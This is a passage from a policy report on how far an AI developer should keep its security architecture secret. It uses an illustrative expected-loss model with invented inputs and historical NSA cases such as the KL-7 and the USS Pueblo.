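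The resulting list has 44 methods in nine categories. Only ten fall into the four categories covering software flaws, stolen credentials and weak access controls. Another seven involve human sources, such as bribed employees, job candidates placed by a foreign service, and former employees. Others involve physical access, surveillance, suppliers and the AI systems themselves. Six of the 44 were not in RAND's earlier work on model weights, and the researchers added them mainly because people can pass on an idea in conversation.

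Workshop participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority. They worried about bribery and planted employees, but also about staff who say too much at a conference or a party. They thought even an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and careless former employees, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

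The study concerns research know-how and does not examine how easily someone could steal a security design. But it describes several properties that make an insight easier or harder to protect, and these help show how far its findings apply to security designs.

| Property | Research insight | Security architecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Sometimes a few sentences | Short for principles, long for maps and monitoring rules |
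| Number of people who need it | Often many researchers and engineers | Many for everyday rules, few for alarm settings and decoys |
| Visibility from outside | Sometimes inferable from a model's behaviour | Low, apart from what the company publishes |
| Usefulness elsewhere | Often high, since other developers can apply it | Low, since it describes one company |
| How long it stays valuable | Until others discover or surpass it | Until the owner changes it |

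The finding about human sources probably carries over best. An employee who can explain a training method in conversation can just as easily explain that two people must approve a download, and probably knows who they are. The employee is much less likely to know every alarm setting or remember a map of several thousand machines, so a spy would need documents or someone on the security team for those details.

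Fewer attackers would probably want details of a developer's security than of its training methods. A rival company could use a better training method in its own models, and a state could pass one to several of its laboratories, but a map of Anthropic's internal network is useful mainly for attacking Anthropic. An intelligence service that had recruited one of the company's researchers might therefore ask about training first, and about security only if it planned to steal the weights.

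Developers also have more control over how long a stolen security design stays useful. Google would have to build different chips to make Ding's description of its chips outdated, but a developer can replace its decoys in a week. This works only for parts that are quick to change, and a recruited employee who stays at the company can report the changes, much as Walker kept supplying new keys.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation (giving people only the information they need) as the main defence. It suits security designs particularly well because most researchers need to know how to request access to a model but can do their jobs without knowing what the monitoring looks for. At the highest levels, compartmentalisation requires isolated buildings and limits on travel and conversation, which would make research slower and less pleasant.

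The ranking is based on the judgement of 20 people, not on a count of thefts. AI agents have become better at hacking since the workshop, which may have made software attacks more important relative to recruitment.

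## Estimating what an AI developer loses from exposure

If an AI developer's whole security architecture becomes public, the developer's loss depends on how many attackers try to break in, how many of them already knew the design, how much the design helps the rest, and how much harm a successful theft does. The simple model below combines these factors. It is original to this report and all its inputs are invented, so the results illustrate the argument but don't estimate any real company's losses.

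### The model

For each level of attacker on RAND's scale, the model uses this formula and then adds up the results:

added expected loss per year = n × (1 − k) × (s1 − s0) × L

- n is the number of serious attempts a year.
- k is prior knowledge, the chance that the attacker already knew what leaked.
- s0 is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker lacks this knowledge, and s1 is the chance if the attacker has it.
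- L is the loss from one successful attempt.

The formula comes from comparing the years before and after the leak. Before the leak, attackers who know the design make a share k of the attempts and succeed with probability s1, while the others succeed with probability s0. Afterwards, everyone succeeds with probability s1. The added loss comes only from attackers who learned the design from the leak, because those who already knew it do no better.

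In the invented example, a loss of 100 stands for the harm done when a state steals the developer's model weights.

| Level | n | k | s0 | s1 | L | Expected loss before the leak | Added by the leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 100 | 46.00 | 4.00 |
| OC4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 100 | 29.50 | 10.50 |
| OC3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 30 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
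| OC1 and OC2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | | | 78.75 | 17.45 |

At OC4, for example, 70 percent of the five attempts a year, or 3.5, come from attackers who did not know the design. The leak makes each of these 3 percentage points more likely to succeed, which adds 0.105 thefts a year and a loss of 10.5. The total of 17.45 equals about one extra theft by a state every six years.

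OC5 attackers cause most of the expected loss before the leak, but OC4 attackers cause most of the increase after it, because they make more attempts and are less likely to know the design already. A developer that considers only the most capable attackers could therefore underestimate how much a leak would add to its expected loss.

### Varying prior knowledge

People who say that a leak teaches top-tier attackers nothing are in effect saying that k is close to 1 for both OC4 and OC5. Changing those two inputs gives these results:

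| k for OC5 | k for OC4 | Added loss | Share from weaker attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 17.45 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 14.45 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.45 | 54% |
| 0 | 0 | 27.95 | 11% |

Raising k to 0.9 for OC5 alone reduces the added loss by only about a sixth. Weaker attackers account for more than half of the added loss only when k is also 0.9 for OC4. Prior knowledge requires access, use and currency, so for k to reach 0.9, each would need a probability of about 97 percent. That may be believable for one very determined intelligence service and one poorly defended company, but much less so for the many agencies and state-sponsored groups that can run OC4 operations.

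Whatever the inputs, a high k reduces the added loss only at the levels where it applies. But OC4 adds the most loss in the example only because there are five OC4 attempts a year. With one attempt a year, it would add 2.1, less than the 4.0 from OC5.

The result also depends on what leaks. If the material included a working password that raised an OC3 attacker's chance of success from 0.5 percent to 5 percent, and the other inputs stayed the same, OC3 attackers would add 25.65 to the loss. Weaker attackers would then account for 64 percent of the total added loss of 40.25. If the leak only repeated controls that the developer had already described publicly, k would be 1 for every attacker and the added loss would be zero. A developer would therefore do better to run the calculation separately for each part of its architecture.

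A leak might not help a top-tier attacker for two reasons. The attacker may already have the design, which is a claim about k, or may be able to succeed without it, which would make s1 hardly larger than s0. The second reason is close to Adam Shostack's point that attackers may already know enough.

It is easy to count attackers' prior knowledge twice. In the example, 46 percent of OC5 attempts succeed before the leak, but this average includes attackers who already know the design. Using 0.46 for s0 and then multiplying by 1 − k would give an added loss of 1.6 instead of 4.

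Intelligence agencies have tried to make such estimates. David Boak worked on protecting American communications for decades and taught the subject to NSA staff. The second volume of his lectures, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1981), describes a method called VULTURE PROBE, which estimated how much each security measure reduced an enemy's chance of reaching its objectives. It helped the NSA decide which information most needed protection.

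Boak was less happy about estimating how many people could safely share a key. He complained of having to "quantify" things that nobody could measure, such as the integrity of staff. The NSA was generally comfortable with 250 to 400 holders per key, but it had accepted one network with 5,945 copies. An AI developer would have similar trouble choosing a value for k, but it could still use the model to find out which guesses would change its decision.

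### What the model leaves out

A leak may attract attackers who would have left the developer alone. One more OC4 attempt a year, by someone who has read the leaked design, would add 1 × 0.08 × 100 = 8, almost half the total in the original calculation. One more OC5 attempt every two years would add 25. But a leak could also discourage attackers by showing them that the defences are good. If OC4 attempts fell from five to four, the increase at that level would be 2.5 instead of 10.5.

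The model also assumes that the developer changes nothing for a year. If after three months it replaced everything that had leaked, and attacks came evenly throughout the year, the leak would add about 4.4 to the expected loss. The replacement would help more than this figure suggests, because attackers who had secretly known the old design would lose their advantage too. With an equally good design that no attacker knew, the expected loss would be 68.1 a year, compared with 78.75 before the leak. Three months of exposure followed by nine months with the new design would bring the year's expected loss to 75.1, slightly less than if nothing had leaked.

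This calculation ignores the cost of the work, and a developer can't replace the layout of its network in three months. The developer could also have changed the design without a leak. If a developer believes that foreign services know its alarm settings and decoys, the sensible response is to change them regularly.

Outside reviewers might reduce the loss by finding mistakes. In the example, the leak raises the expected loss from 78.75 to 96.2, so their advice would have to cut every attacker's chance of success by 18 percent to cancel the increase. That seems a lot to expect for a private network that outsiders can't lawfully test, although one serious mistake might account for that much of the risk.

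Attackers can also pass on what they steal. The example assigns a loss of 30 to a theft by an OC3 group because it assumes that criminals can do less with model weights than a state can. If the group sold the weights to a state, the loss could be 100. OC3 would then add 9.5 to the total instead of 2.85, and weaker attackers would account for 40 percent of it. A thief who published the weights, as Lapsus$ did with source code, might do more harm than any single state. But the model counts the full loss again whenever a second state steals the same weights, which probably overstates the harm from repeated thefts.

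### The KL-7 cipher machine

The NSA has long had to decide how closely to guard a design that is supposed to stay secure even if exposed. One of its best-documented cases is the KL-7, a portable cipher machine that the United States and its allies used from the 1950s to the early 1980s.

The KL-7 encrypted each letter by sending an electric current through eight rotors, wheels with scrambled wiring inside. Seven of them turned in an irregular pattern between letters, so the scrambling kept changing. Each rotor had 36 contacts on either side, ten more than there are letters in the alphabet. If the current came out on one of the extra ten, it went back to the start and through the rotors again. The key specified which rotors to use, in what order, and how to set them.

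According to Rijmenants (2022), in *History of the TSEC/KL-7 ADONIS & POLLUX*, the designers of the KL-7 cipher machine expected the Soviet Union to get hold of one eventually because the United States planned to share it with all of NATO. They therefore followed Kerckhoffs's principle and made its security depend on the keys. Manufacturers had produced about 25,000 machines by 1966. The NSA approved the KL-7 for top-secret messages because it was confident that the Soviets could not read them even with full technical details of the machine.

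The NSA nevertheless kept the design classified, and hid some details even from the technicians who repaired the machines. It did not let them measure which contact on one side of a rotor was wired to which contact on the other. To find a broken wire, they laid the rotor on a metal plate that touched all the contacts on one side, then tested each contact on the other side. This showed whether a wire was broken without revealing where it went.

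The Soviet Union did get the KL-7's design. In 1963 Joseph Helmich, an American army warrant officer in France, began selling the Soviets technical information about the machine, for which he received $131,000. He also supplied key lists until 1966, which let them read messages from American troops in Vietnam. He did not confess until 1981.

John Walker, who sold the keys to the KW-7, also sold keys and maintenance manuals for the KL-47, the Navy's version of the KL-7. The Soviets used this material to build their own version and decrypted at least a million messages, according to Crypto Museum. Because both men sold keys as well as technical information, these cases don't show how well the design would have protected messages if it alone had leaked.

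In 1953 American and British experts expected the more secure way of operating the KL-7 to stay secure for at least ten years. By the mid-1960s computers had become powerful enough that the machine no longer seemed sufficiently secure, and users often encrypted vital messages a second time with another system. A design that is safe to expose today may become unsafe within fifteen years, and the owner can't undo the exposure.

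The Canadian Navy sent the last KL-7 message on 30 June 1983, but Crypto Museum's *TSEC/KL-7* reports that the machine's rotor drum and the mechanism that turned the rotors remained classified until March 2021. (The same page gives 2009 as the date of declassification.) In February 2011, the museum itself had revealed how the mechanism worked, so if the 2021 date is right, the mechanism stayed officially secret for ten years after anyone could read about it online.

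### The NSA's reasons for secrecy

Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973) is a set of NSA lectures that was originally secret. A US government panel declassified more of it in 2015. In the *Fourth Lecture*, Boak explains that the agency had to design its cipher machines expecting some to be lost, because each type was supposed to last 15 to 20 years. In that time, enemies would overrun military units, planes would crash in hostile territory and people would defect. The agency could not afford to replace 25,000 KL-7s every time this happened.

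Users naturally asked why they should then pay for guards and vaults to protect the machines. Boak gave several reasons:

- Machines sometimes fail in ways that weaken the encryption before anyone notices. An enemy who understands the machine has a better chance of exploiting the failure.
- Operators make mistakes, which may be harmless if the enemy doesn't understand the system. On the KL-7 there were a dozen or more to make.
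- People lose keys. The agency recorded 325 losses and unauthorised viewings in the 1972 fiscal year, and a stolen key is usually of little use to someone who doesn't know how the machine works.
- An enemy with a machine in a laboratory can measure the stray radio signals it gives off, and then knows what to listen for near a working one.
- Codebreakers generally can't start work on a system until they know how it operates. Boak considered this the most important reason.

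Most of these reasons concern systems that don't work exactly as their designers intended. A cipher machine may be safe in enemy hands as long as it works, the operator follows the rules and nobody loses a key. An AI developer can have similar failures, such as an alarm that has stopped recording, a temporary exception that an engineer forgot to remove, or a stolen login. An attacker who knows the architecture is more likely to notice and exploit them. In the model's terms, s1 usually stays above s0 even for a good design.

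Boak had good evidence for the fifth reason, because the NSA's own codebreakers had spent heavily on learning how foreign systems worked. But the reason applies most directly to an analyst who has only intercepted messages. An intruder in a company's network can learn about the system and attack it at the same time.

### The papers aboard the Pueblo

The NSA applied this reasoning to a real loss after North Korea captured the USS Pueblo in 1968. The ship carried four types of cipher machine, including the KL-47 and the KW-7. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) rated the lost equipment's threat to future messages in those systems as "zero", because the machines could withstand attackers who knew how they worked. It added that detailed knowledge of American practices would make stolen keys much easier to exploit.

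An earlier and longer study, NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (February 1969), considered it unlikely, though possible, that an enemy had the keys. By then, Walker had been selling keys to the Soviet Union for more than a year. The assessment of the machines may have been correct, but the overall assessment was too optimistic because the NSA didn't know what else its enemy had. A developer assessing a leak has the same difficulty. It may judge a map of its network harmless without a login, unaware that someone has already stolen a login.

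The North Koreans also questioned the crew. The ship's technicians told them only what they could eventually have worked out from the captured machines and manuals, but the NSA estimated that the answers saved them three to six months of analysis. Similarly, a leak might still help a state that would have discovered an AI developer's defences anyway, especially if a few more months would have given the developer time to repair a gap.

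Eleven general documents aboard the ship are probably the closest historical parallel to a leaked security architecture. They described how the United States physically protected, transported and counted its cryptographic material, and which networks used which systems. The NSA found that losing them had caused no direct damage, but it expected attempts to steal the material to be "intensified and carried out in a more systematic and effective manner." In the model, this would raise both n and s1, so a calculation that held the number of attempts constant would have missed part of the damage.

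### Boak on whether the enemy already knows

By the 1970s users wanted the NSA to declassify much of its battlefield equipment. They argued, among other things, that the designers already assumed the enemy would get it. Boak answers in his second volume that such a loss is "not certain, not necessarily early after design or deployment, and not universal". Even if one or two countries had obtained a machine, about 160 others had not.

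Some people also argued that information was not worth protecting once parts of it were public. Boak replied that "hostile intelligence is not ubiquitous" and that the United States should not compile the information for its enemies. An official document would also confirm which of the published details were true. The same applies to an AI developer whose engineers have mentioned parts of its defences in talks and job advertisements. An intelligence service might never have collected these details, or might not know which were still correct.

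The best evidence that secrecy can work against a top-tier attacker comes from the NSA's attempts to read Soviet messages. The agency was spending tens of millions of dollars trying to learn how the Soviet Union protected its communications, a subject on which the Soviets had published practically nothing in more than 30 years. Boak reports that this secrecy had greatly delayed American efforts to read some of the messages and had defeated other efforts altogether. He was making a case for secrecy, but he was writing in a classified document for colleagues who could check the claim. However, the Soviet Union was a closed society, and few AI developers could be as secretive.

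Classification also affected how carefully people treated equipment. During a large military exercise in Europe in 1974, counter-intelligence teams tried to get at least half an hour of unrestricted access to army radios and to classified voice-encryption machines called NESTOR. They succeeded with dozens of radios, and sometimes drove off with the jeeps that carried them. They succeeded with only one NESTOR, on a jeep in a guarded motor pool during a snowstorm at night. However, a team that targeted classified equipment on Air Force planes succeeded at three bases in a row before a custodian became suspicious.

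The NSA tried leaving two newer voice-encryption machines unclassified. Users lost whole machines within a few months and demonstrated others to Boy Scouts. When the agency complained, people asked why it had not classified the machines if losing them did so much damage. A developer that calls its network plans harmless may get a similar response from its staff.

### Publishing, redacting or keeping details private

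In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park argue that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, since someone else may still find it, and that a hidden design can give its owner a false sense of security. They say openness lets outsiders find mistakes and other designers learn from them. They also argue that people who can't realistically avoid a technology need grounds to trust it, even if they don't understand how it works.

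This case is strong for a cipher or a program that millions of people use, because many outsiders have a reason to examine it and can do so safely. The case is weaker for one company's internal network. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix the flaws quickly. They mainly discuss openness about AI systems, not the networks that protect them, and they don't call for disclosing every detail.

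In the model, publishing the whole architecture has the same direct cost as leaking it, 17.45 a year. The alternative is to design the system as if attackers knew it, and keep the details private anyway. Suppose a redesign halves the advantage that knowledge gives at every level, so that s1 for OC5 falls from 0.50 to 0.45, for example. The expected losses per year would be:

| | Details private | Details public |
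| --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 78.75 | 96.20 |
| Design in which knowledge helps half as much | 73.43 | 82.15 |

The redesign reduces the expected loss whether or not the details are public. It also makes secrecy less valuable, since publication now adds 8.7 to the expected loss instead of 17.45. Secrecy is still the better choice unless outside review would cut every attacker's chance of success by about 11 percent. A reduction that large is plausible for a standard gateway that many companies use, but much less so for a list of decoys.

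Redaction lets a developer publish the security details that benefit from review and give attackers little advantage. For example, it could describe its two-person rule and its limits on outgoing data, but leave out who approves access, the alarm settings and the gaps it hasn't repaired. Redaction is difficult to do well, though, because, as Boak pointed out, many pieces of information may be harmless separately and damaging together. This makes it hard to tell which ones need to be secret.

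Companies may also redact too much. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises an article in which Peter Swire treats an owner's security and competitive motives for secrecy as largely independent. A developer might say a passage would help hackers when it is worried about rivals. A reviewer could ask the company which attackers would benefit and how. If the company can't name a plausible attack the passage would make easier, its reason for redacting is probably commercial or a wish to avoid embarrassment.

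Secrecy has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Boak listed delays, extra security and reduced efficiency, and thought the most serious intangible drawback was that people might not use a system because protecting it was too much trouble. If an AI developer tells only three people how its alarms work, there may be nobody else who can notice when an alarm is set wrongly. Boak's answer was to decide each case separately, without presuming in favour of either secrecy or openness.

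For an AI developer, the best default is probably to publish its principles and main controls, design everything as if a capable enemy had read the plans, and keep the remaining details private while letting a few trusted outsiders examine them. The NSA's example supports less secrecy than the agency itself practised. In its final report on the Pueblo, the NSA judged that the main potential long-term loss was of intelligence, because other countries could copy American methods and become harder to spy on. But an AI developer that wants all model weights to be safe from theft benefits if other developers copy its defences. Once the developer has stopped using a design and none of its current systems depend on that design, it has little security reason to wait decades before publishing it.
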